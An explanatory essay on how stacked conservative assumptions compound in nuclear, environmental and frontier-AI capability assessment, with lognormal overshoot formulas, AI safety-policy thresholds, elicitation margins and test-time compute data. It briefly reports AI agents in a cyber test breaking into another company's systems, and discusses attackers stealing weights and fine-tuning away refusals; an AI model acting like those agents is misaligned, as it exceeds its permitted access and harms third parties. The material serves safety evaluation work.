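# How stacked conservative assumptions compound in AI capability assessment

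## Safety margins in reactors and capability thresholds in AI

In safety analysis, a conservative assumption is one that an analyst chooses because it errs towards overstating danger, even when a more accurate one is available. Nuclear engineers have used such assumptions since the early days of reactor licensing. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, now make similar assumptions when they judge whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

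A single cautious assumption seldom causes trouble, but when an analyst combines several, the result is far more extreme than any one of them, and the analyst may not notice. Nuclear safety specialists have had decades to work out how to handle this problem, whereas AI developers only began publishing safety policies in September 2023. The nuclear field's experience is therefore useful for AI, as long as one accounts for the differences between the two fields.

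### How a reactor safety analysis works

The analysis starts from an assumed accident, such as a break in a large pipe in the cooling circuit. The analyst usually assumes a further failure, such as an emergency pump that doesn't start, and then runs a computer program that simulates how the plant responds. *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2019 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes this procedure. Many countries have adopted the agency's standards as their own rules. The program calculates pressures, temperatures, flow rates and other quantities for each part of the plant at each moment of the accident. The analyst then compares the quantity that matters, such as the highest temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel or the radiation dose to a worker, with a limit that the regulator has approved. The safety margin is the distance between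 the result and the limit.

Nobody knows the exact temperature at which a given piece of cladding will fail, so regulators usually set the limit some way short of the point where damage begins. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) attributes this further margin to that uncertainty. A result that just reaches the limit therefore still leaves some room, though it is hard to say how much. The calculation, the limit, or both can be conservative.

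Engineers call this kind of analysis deterministic because it assumes the accident happens and tests only whether the plant can withstand it. Probabilistic analysis covers far more scenarios and estimates how often each would happen. It gained ground after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island convinced the industry that it had to look beyond its standard list of accidents. Its practitioners normally aim for realistic values. AI capability assessment is much closer to deterministic analysis. An assessor assumes a hostile user and asks how much the model could help them, without considering how many such users there are.

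### Conservative values, best estimates and worst cases

The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) is a guide by UK nuclear operators for people who write safety cases, the documents in which an operator argues that a facility is safe. In the guide's example, a worker's dose in an accident is 60 millisieverts (mSv) on conservative assumptions, while the best estimate is 15 mSv. Elsewhere the Forum gives 20 mSv as an example of a dose threshold for a worker. The conservative figure is three times this threshold and the best estimate is below it, although both describe the same accident at the same facility.

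A best estimate is the most accurate value the evidence supports, with no deliberate lean in either direction. That sounds precise but isn't, because the phrase can mean the mean (the arithmetic average), the median (the value with half the probability on each side) or the mode (the single most likely value). For a symmetrical, single-peaked distribution all of these coincide. Quantities in accident analysis often have a long upper tail instead, and analysts commonly describe them with a log-normal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the familiar bell curve. If the median is *m* and the standard deviation of the logarithm is *s*, then:

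- mode = *m* × exp(−*s*²)
- mean = *m* × exp(*s*²/2)

With a median dose of 10 mSv and *s* = 1, the mode is about 3.7 mSv and the mean about 16.5 mSv, so two analysts could each report an honest "best estimate" and differ by a factor of more than four. A conservative analyst who chose the 95th percentile, which the true dose has a 5% chance of exceeding, would report about 52 mSv. The Forum recommends the mean for safety work, but whichever value assessors prefer, they have to name it in the report.

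A worst case is a stronger claim than a conservative value because it implies that no credible case is worse. Analysts sometimes use the worst case as their conservative value, but the Forum cautions that this may be more conservative than necessary.

Analysts make conservative assumptions mostly because of uncertainty. The Forum describes a tank of liquid whose radioactivity varies. An analyst who uses the average may calculate a dose just under the threshold when there is a significant chance of exceeding it. At the top of the range, the liquid may also be radioactive enough to heat itself, which allows kinds of failure that would not show up in an analysis based on the average. Engineers call such a sudden worsening a cliff edge, and it is the guide's best argument for conservatism.

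The other motive is convenience. An operator with a store of sealed radioactive sources can treat every one as if it were the strongest and do a single calculation. The Forum recommends this shortcut as long as it does not force needlessly heavy precautions on the weaker sources. However, readers of the finished document often cannot tell whether a conservative assumption reflects real doubt or saved labor, and sometimes the author has not disclosed the assumption at all. The Forum therefore wants authors to label their conservative assumptions.

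### From all-conservative analysis to best estimate plus uncertainty

Early reactor analysts used conservative assumptions for nearly everything, including the physics in the code, to keep the work simple and to make up for what they did not yet understand. The best-known example is Appendix K of the US reactor regulations, which prescribes how to calculate whether the emergency cooling system can handle an accident. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency classifies it as "very conservative". Experiments then filled in much of the missing physics. In the late 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its emergency-cooling rule to let operators submit realistic calculations instead, provided they accounted for the uncertainty.

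This led to an approach called best estimate plus uncertainty (BEPU). The analyst computes a realistic result, carries the uncertainty of the inputs through the calculation, and compares a stated percentile of the outcome with the limit. The first BEPU method was the American CSAU (code scaling, applicability and uncertainty), and several others followed.

The IAEA now lists four options, which differ in where the analyst may use realistic assumptions. In the table below, "system availability" means which pumps, valves and backup supplies the analyst lets the simulated plant use, and "plant conditions" means the state of the plant when the accident starts and the outside influences on it afterwards.

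| Option | What the analyst treats realistically | What stays deliberately cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Nothing | The code, system availability and plant conditions |
| Combined | The code | System availability and plant conditions |
| BEPU | The code and some of the plant conditions | System availability and the remaining plant conditions |
| Realistic | All three | Nothing |

Few analysts use the fully conservative option today. The IAEA advises against it for new work because it can hide important phenomena and because conservative assumptions about different parameters may cancel each other out. The agency's one exception is for cases where scientific knowledge and experimental support are limited.

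The combined option is common for the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. BEPU instead combines the uncertainties statistically, because all the parameters are very unlikely to be at their most pessimistic values at once. It keeps a conservative assumption about which safety systems will work, and the IAEA still counts it as a conservative method, though less so than the combined option. Caution therefore persisted as the methods developed, and only the fully realistic option drops the deliberate conservatism, along with the quantified uncertainty. Engineers reserve that option for purposes such as studying accidents more severe than the design basis or justifying what operators should do in an emergency.

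In practice, analysts tend to mix the table's combined option with BEPU, using best-estimate inputs where they have plenty of data and conservative ones where data are scarce.

### How developers test a model against a capability threshold

An AI safety policy also needs a threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes several kinds. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold caps the probability and size of harm, much as aviation regulators cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It is the most direct measure but the hardest to apply, because AI has no record of past failures comparable to aviation's.

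Most developers have adopted a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Thresholds are practical because testers can measure what a model does more easily than the chance that someone will come to harm. But when a model crosses the threshold, the public learns nothing definite about that chance.

Twelve developers had published safety policies when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Several developers have since revised their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for each danger. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one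 that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) illustrates the procedure. Staff trace the foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and define each threshold as the smallest set of abilities that a model would need. They then run tests, and much of this work is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. A model that fails a task on one attempt may succeed with a code editor and a hundred attempts. Google also sets an alert threshold, which a model is meant to reach before the real one. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and outside experts judge how close it is to the real threshold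 and draw up a response, usually tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that define it, which a thief could copy) and restrictions on what the released product will do. If the model is still far from the real threshold, Google may just move the alert.

OpenAI's Astra went through the whole sequence in the summer of 2026. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls, and began monitoring every use of the model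 as an agent.

In later tests, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model writes working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the material had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a fresh version from 20 newly disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor. In tests run by experts, Astra also found flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and chained them into working attacks. By September 1, when OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened the safeguards until it judged them sufficient, and planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first.

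By then, OpenAI was revising the framework itself, after AI agents taking a cyber test had broken into another company's systems. Constantin (2026) reported the rewrite in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

A reactor engineer would find it odd that, in the Astra case, no calculation connects a numerical benchmark score to the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems." Experts have to use judgment to get from one to the other. Anthropic openly admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is under control.

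### What assessors add to the score

Because the judgment is uncertain, assessors lean towards caution in four main ways. They add an elicitation margin to the measured score for ability that the test did not draw out, because, as Google explains, other people may try much harder than the testers did. They allow for attacker fine-tuning, in which hostile users train the model further to remove its refusals or add dangerous skill. They add a compute buffer for the capability that a line of models may gain before its next test. This buffer is often measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms (three times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient makes nine times the effective compute). They use a rule-out standard for doubt about the threshold itself, treating it as crossed unless the evidence shows that it is not, as OpenAI did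 with Astra in August.

Elicitation margins, fine-tuning allowances and compute buffers all raise the estimate of a model's ability, and the rule-out standard in effect lowers the threshold it is compared against. A reactor analysis can likewise be conservative in both the result and the limit, so the nuclear experience with compounding looks relevant.

### Where the comparison is weakest

The IAEA could recommend realistic codes because experimenters had spent years checking the codes' predictions against measurements from test rigs and recorded events in working plants. The physics of water and steel doesn't change, so a code that has passed such checks stays useful. AI assessors have no such stable subject, because new models replace old ones within months and an existing model becomes more capable when someone connects it to better tools. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,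 published in September 2026, OpenAI presents safety cases as a goal but concedes that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Under the IAEA's exception for poorly understood systems, heavy conservatism may still be appropriate in AI testing, even though reactor analysis has mostly moved away from it.

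Misuse is a deeper difference between reactors and AI. BEPU relies on a plant's parameters almost never all being at their worst together, which is a reasonable assumption for pipes and pumps. But a capable attacker can make the pessimistic assumptions about elicitation and fine-tuning come true together by taking a model's weights, training away its refusals, adding the best available tools and paying for extra computing time. How many attackers have the skill and money to do this is an empirical question, and much of the case for or against stacking the allowances depends on the answer.

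## What happens when upper bounds are multiplied

Many safety calculations multiply a chain of uncertain numbers. To estimate a worker's dose from an airborne release, an analyst might take the amount of radioactive material present and multiply it by the fraction that escapes and by the share that filters and other barriers let through. If the analyst makes each of the three inputs ten times worse than its best estimate, the dose comes out at 1,000 times the best estimate. The Safety Case Forum uses this example to warn UK nuclear operators about this compounding, which it thinks safety analysts often fail to appreciate.

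Excessive caution can stay hidden until someone takes a measurement. In one of the Forum's cases, analysts overestimated the dose rate from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed a door interlock to keep people out when radiation was high. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door opened. The interlock was working properly, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trip it.

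The product of the upper bounds should be compared with an upper bound on the dose itself, such as its 95th percentile, because a cautious analyst wants a figure above the best estimate. A factor of 1,000 over the best estimate doesn't by itself show that the product is too high. To find the 95th percentile, the analyst has to work out how the uncertainties combine.

### The formula for independent factors

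Risk analysts had often used numerical examples to illustrate compounding. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) proposed explaining it more clearly with algebra. Its main case is a risk equal to the product of several independent inputs, each with a lognormal distribution, the long-tailed kind introduced in the previous section.

Suppose there are *n* factors, and the logarithm of each has the same standard deviation *s*, called the factor's spread. Let *z* be the normal score of the chosen percentile, which is the number of standard deviations it lies above the mean of a bell curve. For the 95th percentile, *z* is 1.645.

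1. Setting one factor at its chosen percentile multiplies its median by exp(*zs*).
2. Setting all *n* factors there multiplies the product of the medians by exp(*nzs*).
3. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Because the factors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up to *ns*², so the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of *s*√*n*.
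4. The true percentile of the product is therefore the product of the medians times exp(*zs*√*n*).

The analyst's result contains *n* where the true percentile contains √*n*. The square root appears because when one factor is unusually high, the others are mostly ordinary or low and partly cancel it. Comparing steps 2 and 4 gives the two quantities that matter:

- normal score of the analyst's result = *z*√*n*
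- overshoot = exp(*zs*(*n* − √*n*))

The overshoot is the ratio of the analyst's result to the true percentile. The table applies both formulas to factors set at their 95th percentiles. Its last column assumes a spread of 1, so each factor's 95th percentile is about five times its median.

| Number of factors | Percentile of the result | Chance that the true value is higher | Overshoot if *s* = 1 |
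|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | None |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 8 times |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 27 times |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 94 times |

The third column shows the chance that the product exceeds the analyst's figure. For three factors, this chance is about 17 times larger than the 1 in 8,000 found by multiplying the 5% chances together. Multiplying them counts only the cases where all three factors exceed their 95th percentiles at once, but the product can also exceed the analyst's figure when one factor is extremely high and the others are only moderately high.

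The spread of the factors strongly affects the overshoot but not the percentile of the result. If each factor's 95th percentile is only 1.4 times its median (a spread of 0.2), multiplying three of these bounds still gives a result at the 99.8th percentile, but it is only about 50% too high. Few people would object to that much extra margin. An extreme percentile therefore doesn't prove that an analysis is badly wrong, and anyone who complains about compounding should also say how large the overshoot is.

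We can use the formula to reassess the Forum's factor of 1,000. Suppose that the three best estimates are medians and the tenfold values are 95th percentiles, which implies a spread of 1.4. The true 95th percentile of the dose is then 54 times the median, so the analyst's figure is about 19 times too high. That is a serious error, but removing all the conservatism and reporting the median would be a worse one, because the result would be 54 times too low.

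Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, analyzed a fictitious accident at a nuclear facility with lognormal inputs and also found large gaps between the true 95th percentile and the result of setting every input at its upper bound. Jamali thinks the result becomes extreme faster than even expert analysts expect. This is plausible given how the values in the table grow, since each added factor seems as modest a precaution as the last.

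### When compounding is weak

Real inputs rarely have equal spreads. If the spreads are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ, the formulas become:

- normal score of the result = *z* × (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / √(*s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ²)
- overshoot = exp(*z* × [(*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) − √(*s*₁² + … + *s*ₙ²)])

When one spread is much larger than the rest, the plain sum and the square root are nearly equal, and most of the overshoot disappears. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on this point when critics attacked its estimates of health risks. The critics implied that two inputs at their 95th percentiles put the result above the 99th percentile, and that three put it above the 99.9th. EPA (2004), in *An Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices*, accepted this reasoning for inputs that all vary equally, but replied that real inputs seldom do. (Even for equal lognormal inputs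 the critics slightly overstated the effect, as the table shows.)

In EPA's example exposure calculation, the concentration of a chemical varies by a factor of 1,000, while the other inputs, such as the volume of air a person breathes in a day, vary by about 25% either way. If these ranges hold the middle 90% of values, the standard deviation on a natural-log scale is about 2.1 for the concentration and 0.14 for each of the others. Setting the concentration and three such minor inputs at their 95th percentiles gives a result near the 97th percentile, about 1.9 times the true 95th percentile. If the same total uncertainty were split equally among four inputs, the result would be about 32 times the true 95th percentile.

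Correlation can weaken compounding too. When factors rise and fall together perfectly, they all reach their 95th percentiles at the same time, so the stacked result is the true 95th percentile and there is no overshoot, however many factors there are. If the correlation is partial, and every pair of logarithms has a correlation of *r*, the spread of the product is *s*√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*) instead of *s*√*n*. With five factors, a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the overshoot falls from 94 times to about 6, and the result lands at the 98th percentile. An analyst who assumes independence without checking can therefore greatly exaggerate compounding. This is why it matters so much that the capable attacker described in the previous section can make several AI allowances come true together.

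Adding upper bounds distorts an estimate much less than multiplying them. Regulators add upper bounds when they total the risks from several chemicals at one site. EPA cites a 1997 analysis by Cogliano, who found that the sum of the upper bounds differed from central estimates of the total risk by a factor of 2 to 5. Cogliano agreed that the sum becomes less probable as the number of chemicals grows, but thought it still gave useful information about the overall risk.

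The formulas assume lognormal inputs, but real data are not always lognormal. Jamali briefly tested other distributions and found that they made little difference to the results. This is to be expected when there are many factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve whatever the shape of each one. With few factors, one oddly shaped input can matter more. The Safety Case Forum gives figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste with a mean activity of 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq), a 90th percentile of 2.0 GBq and a maximum of 29 GBq. No lognormal distribution fits these figures, because the 90th percentile of a lognormal is never more than about 2.3 times its mean, and here it is almost seven times. An analyst with data like these should calculate with the data directly and treat the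 formula as a rough guide.

### How large the overshoot has been in practice

Environmental regulators faced this problem before AI developers had safety policies. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) traces EPA's cancer risk estimates through each stage. EPA often assumed that factories ran at full capacity when it estimated their emissions. To estimate benzene exposure from one type of chemical plant, it used weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions were bad for air quality. The industry's analysis suggested that this made the results more than 50% too high on average. To convert doses from mice to humans, EPA scaled them by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about thirteenfold, although studies of substances tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.

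If a risk is the product of five independent factors and each is set at twice its expected value, the resulting estimate is 32 times the expected risk. This holds for any distribution, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. In a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, decision analysts considered just two alternative values for each of three factors, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. EPA's standard procedures would have selected the more conservative alternative at every step.

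Nobody knew which of the perchloroethylene assumptions were right, so the range of estimates reflects that uncertainty, and the true risk could have been near the top. The example therefore doesn't show that the top estimate was too high, but Nichols and Zeckhauser do establish that a decision-maker who sees only that estimate cannot tell how much caution went into it.

Much of the later argument concerned Superfund, the US program for cleaning up toxic-waste sites. EPA's goals were that the remaining cancer risk at a cleaned-up site should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that no more than 5% to 10% of the people potentially exposed should face a risk above the goal. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that EPA undermined these goals by telling assessors in its guidance to combine so many conservative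 inputs that cleanups would protect far more people than the goals required. Someone who wants very strict cleanups can still accept this criticism, because the complaint is that EPA unintentionally exceeded the level of protection it had openly chosen.

Dawoud and Purucker (1996), in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models*, tested how far EPA's default values overshot. The standard equations multiply a contaminant's concentration by a person's daily intake, days of exposure a year, years of exposure and the contaminant's toxicity, then divide by body weight and the period over which the exposure is averaged. For drinking water, EPA's defaults were two liters a day, 350 days a year, for 30 years. Dawoud and Purucker replaced most of the defaults with distributions, mainly from published studies, and repeatedly drew random values from them. They then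 compared EPA's single answer with the 95th percentile of the simulated answers.

They did this for 16 combinations of contaminant type and route of exposure, such as swallowing contaminated soil or inhaling vapor from tap water. In 13 of them, EPA's estimate was no more than 1.8 times the simulated 95th percentile, and in two of those it was lower. This fits the formula for unequal spreads. For cancer-causing contaminants in groundwater, a single input, the number of years a person lives in the same home, accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation.

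In the other three combinations, EPA's answer was 3.3, 6.0 and 7.2 times the simulated 95th percentile. The ratio was largest for adults who swallow contaminated soil, because EPA assumed that an adult swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day and that all of it is contaminated. Dawoud and Purucker's distributions capped the daily amount at 50 milligrams and the contaminated fraction at one half. Each of EPA's assumptions was double the cap, so its answer was about four times the highest value the simulation produced.

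These mostly modest ratios are good evidence that stacking doesn't always produce absurd results, but they cover only part of the calculation. Dawoud and Purucker held concentration and toxicity fixed, and Nichols and Zeckhauser thought toxicity was the most uncertain part. Dawoud and Purucker also treated the inputs to their simulation as independent. They expected that including correlations would narrow the simulated range, perhaps because heavier people tend to drink more water, so their higher intake and higher body weight partly cancel in the equation. A narrower range would make EPA's defaults look somewhat more conservative.

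In *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997) examined 141 Superfund sites and found that EPA's conservative inputs gave risk estimates 27 times higher than mean inputs did. With mean inputs, more than 40% of the sites that required cleanup would have moved into the range where cleanup is optional. They compared EPA's estimate with the mean, while Dawoud and Purucker compared it with the 95th percentile, so the two results are not directly comparable. But we can roughly convert one into the other, because the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is never more than about 3.9 times its mean. If a site's risk is lognormal and its inputs are independent, an estimate 27 times the mean is at least seven times the 95th percentile and lies at or beyond the 99.5th percentile, well above EPA's target of the 90th to 95th.

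In its 2004 reply, EPA defended the Superfund method. Concentrations usually vary far more than the other inputs, and assessors use the average concentration at a site (strictly, an upper confidence limit on the average, to allow for sparse sampling) while setting one or more of the other inputs high. In the four-input example above, combining the average concentration with high values for the three minor inputs gives a result at about the 91st percentile, which is within the target. EPA also quoted a 1994 National Research Council finding that there was little evidence that EPA's estimates were markedly higher than the conventional 95th or 99th percentiles. But EPA conceded that without a detailed uncertainty analysis, nobody could tell where in the plausible range its estimates fell. This weakens the defense considerably, because the critics' main complaint was that nobody knew how conservative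 the results were.

The Safety Case Forum describes a nuclear operator that routinely calculated both a worst case and a best estimate. For doses from material inside the body, the worst case was about 200 times higher. When the operator reviewed its assumptions, it found that even the best estimate included many conservative ones and was conservative enough for safety analysis.

### Choosing which inputs to set high

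An obvious way to avoid compounding is to use the mean for every input, since the means of independent factors multiply to give exactly the mean of the result. Jamali also recommends the mean because it moves to a higher percentile as uncertainty grows. For a lognormal quantity, the mean is at the 69th percentile when the spread is 1 and at the 84th when the spread is 2. An analyst who uses the mean is therefore automatically more cautious about the least certain quantities.

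In extreme cases the mean can even pass the 95th percentile. EPA gives the example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the rest contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, while the mean is about 19.5. (EPA's paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 1.947.)

The best mathematical objection to the complaint about compounding is that a product of upper bounds can fall below the true mean. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, a 1994 appendix by one member of a committee on EPA's methods, makes this objection in defense of a cautious approach. If each input is so uncertain that its 95th percentile lies below its mean, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives a result below the true mean, and each further input of this kind increases the shortfall. Even a regulator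 who wanted only to get the average right would then find the supposedly conservative estimate too low.

The algebra is correct, but a lognormal input's 95th percentile falls below its mean only when the spread exceeds about 3.3, which means the middle 90% of values covers a factor of roughly 50,000. The widest lognormal input in Dawoud and Purucker's simulation, the amount of soil that sticks to skin, has a spread of about 1.2. The objection therefore has little force for ordinary physical and behavioral inputs. It could matter when experts disagree about a quantity by many orders of magnitude, and an analyst should then compare the stacked result with the mean before calling it conservative.

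Using the mean for every input gives a result well below the 95th percentile when the uncertainty is moderate, and safety analysts usually have to be more cautious than that. Jamali's solution, in an earlier bulletin for the US National Nuclear Security Administration, was to set one or two inputs at bounding values and leave nearly all the others at their means. The Safety Case Forum adapted this into a rule that UK operators should typically set two inputs at about their 95th percentiles and use means for the rest. The Forum was slightly concerned about Jamali's version because some dose calculations combine only a few inputs.

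The next table tests these choices on five independent lognormal factors with a spread of 1.

| Choice of inputs | Percentile of the result | Result compared with the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All five at the 95th percentile | 99.99th | 94 times |
| Two at the 95th percentile, three at the mean | 98th | 3 times |
| One at the 95th percentile, four at the mean | 95th | 0.97 times |
| All five at the mean | 87th | 0.3 times |

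Setting one input high happens to give almost exactly the right answer here, and setting two high is moderately cautious. With a smaller spread of 0.5, two high inputs give a result near the 96th percentile, while one gives only the 88th, so the Forum's preference for two is sensible when the analyst is unsure of the spreads. The rule becomes less accurate as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs and a spread of 1, two high values give a result about eight times the true 95th percentile, because the product of the means of so many skewed inputs is already close to that percentile.

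The Forum leaves open which two inputs to set high, and that choice can matter more than how many are set high. Under EPA's more specific 1992 exposure guidelines, assessors who lacked better data were to use maximum or near-maximum values for one or more of "the most sensitive variables" and means for the others. In EPA's example with the highly variable concentration, setting only the concentration high puts the result almost exactly at the 95th percentile. Setting two of the minor inputs high instead, with the concentration at its mean, gives less than half the true 95th-percentile value. An analyst therefore needs at least a rough idea of which inputs are the most uncertain before using the rule. An analyst who also knows each input's distribution can skip the rule and carry the full distributions through the calculation, as in BEPU.

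## Allowances for untapped ability and for attackers who retrain the model

The arithmetic of compounding only helps an AI assessor who has some idea of how large each allowance should be. Researchers have made measurements relevant to two of them, the elicitation margin and the allowance for attacker fine-tuning. Both vary greatly between kinds of task, and they probably partly overlap.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

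A model that solves a task has shown that it can, but one that fails may still be able to solve it under different conditions. It may have refused, misread a tool's output, or used up its budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which a tester could easily fix, from "real" limits with no obvious fix. It also advises testers who have several versions of a model to use the one that scores highest.

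A score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, but a decision to release the model requires an upper bound. The elicitation margin has to cover the difference between them.

Better prompts, tools, repeated attempts, fine-tuning and scaffolds all raise the measured lower bound on a model's ability before the assessor adds any allowance. A scaffold is a program that breaks a task into steps and gives the model what it needs for each one.

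In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to put these methods on a common scale. They estimated how much more training computation a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without each method. A small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning was therefore equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Most of the methods surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

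These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers, whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good, and developers have since built many of the same methods into their models. By March 2024, there were already signs that a competent developer might leave little room for others to improve its model. In a case study of agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, METR (2024) compared OpenAI's improvements after initial training with what modest further effort could add. According to a summary by PulseAugur, OpenAI's work raised the agents' scores by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. METR's changes to prompts and tools added less, and the gain was not statistically significant.

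Assessors have to use judgment to cover whatever gap remains. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one that worries the developer. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and it met a threshold if it passed half the tasks.

A pass mark as low as 10% is reasonable if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognize success. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and about a 90% chance in 22. But a tester who scores the best of ten attempts and then applies the 10% mark to that score counts the same allowance twice. The model then passes with a success rate of only about 1% per attempt, even though nobody decided that 1% was the right figure.

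### Scores as curves over test-time compute

The best recent measurements of the elicitation gap come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They concern test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Testers have to cap this compute, but until recently the exact cap made little difference because models soon got stuck and wasted any extra tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that this changed around November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed.

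McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, followed this up across several fields. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times. When a model's working memory filled up, the scaffold replaced the older material with a summary so that the model could carry on, and the model could keep submitting new answers. For each attempt, the researchers noted how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the height of the resulting curve at a budget of *t* tokens is simply:

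- score at *t* = attempts solved within *t* tokens / all attempts

The next table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went from a typical published level to the largest one tested.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
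| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise, at 11.9 ± 10.4 and 11.7 ± 11.0, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Even so, no single elicitation margin would be right for all five rows. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

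The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because they are measured from a high token budget. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's shorter account of the same research, reports that performance on these two benchmarks rises by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the small gains, because most of the improvement comes before the 7 or 16 million tokens that McFadyen and colleagues treat as the top of the typical range. A reported elicitation gap should therefore include the token budget it starts from.

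McFadyen and colleagues included earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 short hacking exercises. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, which the paper defined as gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million tokens. AISI also has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

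AISI converts these results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on the short exercises, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is shaky because it exceeds the length of any task the models attempted. AISI notes in a separate analysis that the longest exercise in the set takes 12 hours. Two of the models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the longest exercises even with 2.5 million tokens, so the exercises can no longer measure how much of their ability remains untapped.

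### From a curve to a margin

With a curve of success rate against token budget, an assessor can calculate part of the elicitation margin instead of guessing it. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. An assessor worried about an attacker with 50 million tokens should add 25 points if the model was tested at 2 million, and nothing if it was tested at 50 million. For an attacker with 500 million tokens, extending the line would add another 18 points to the 50-million-token result.

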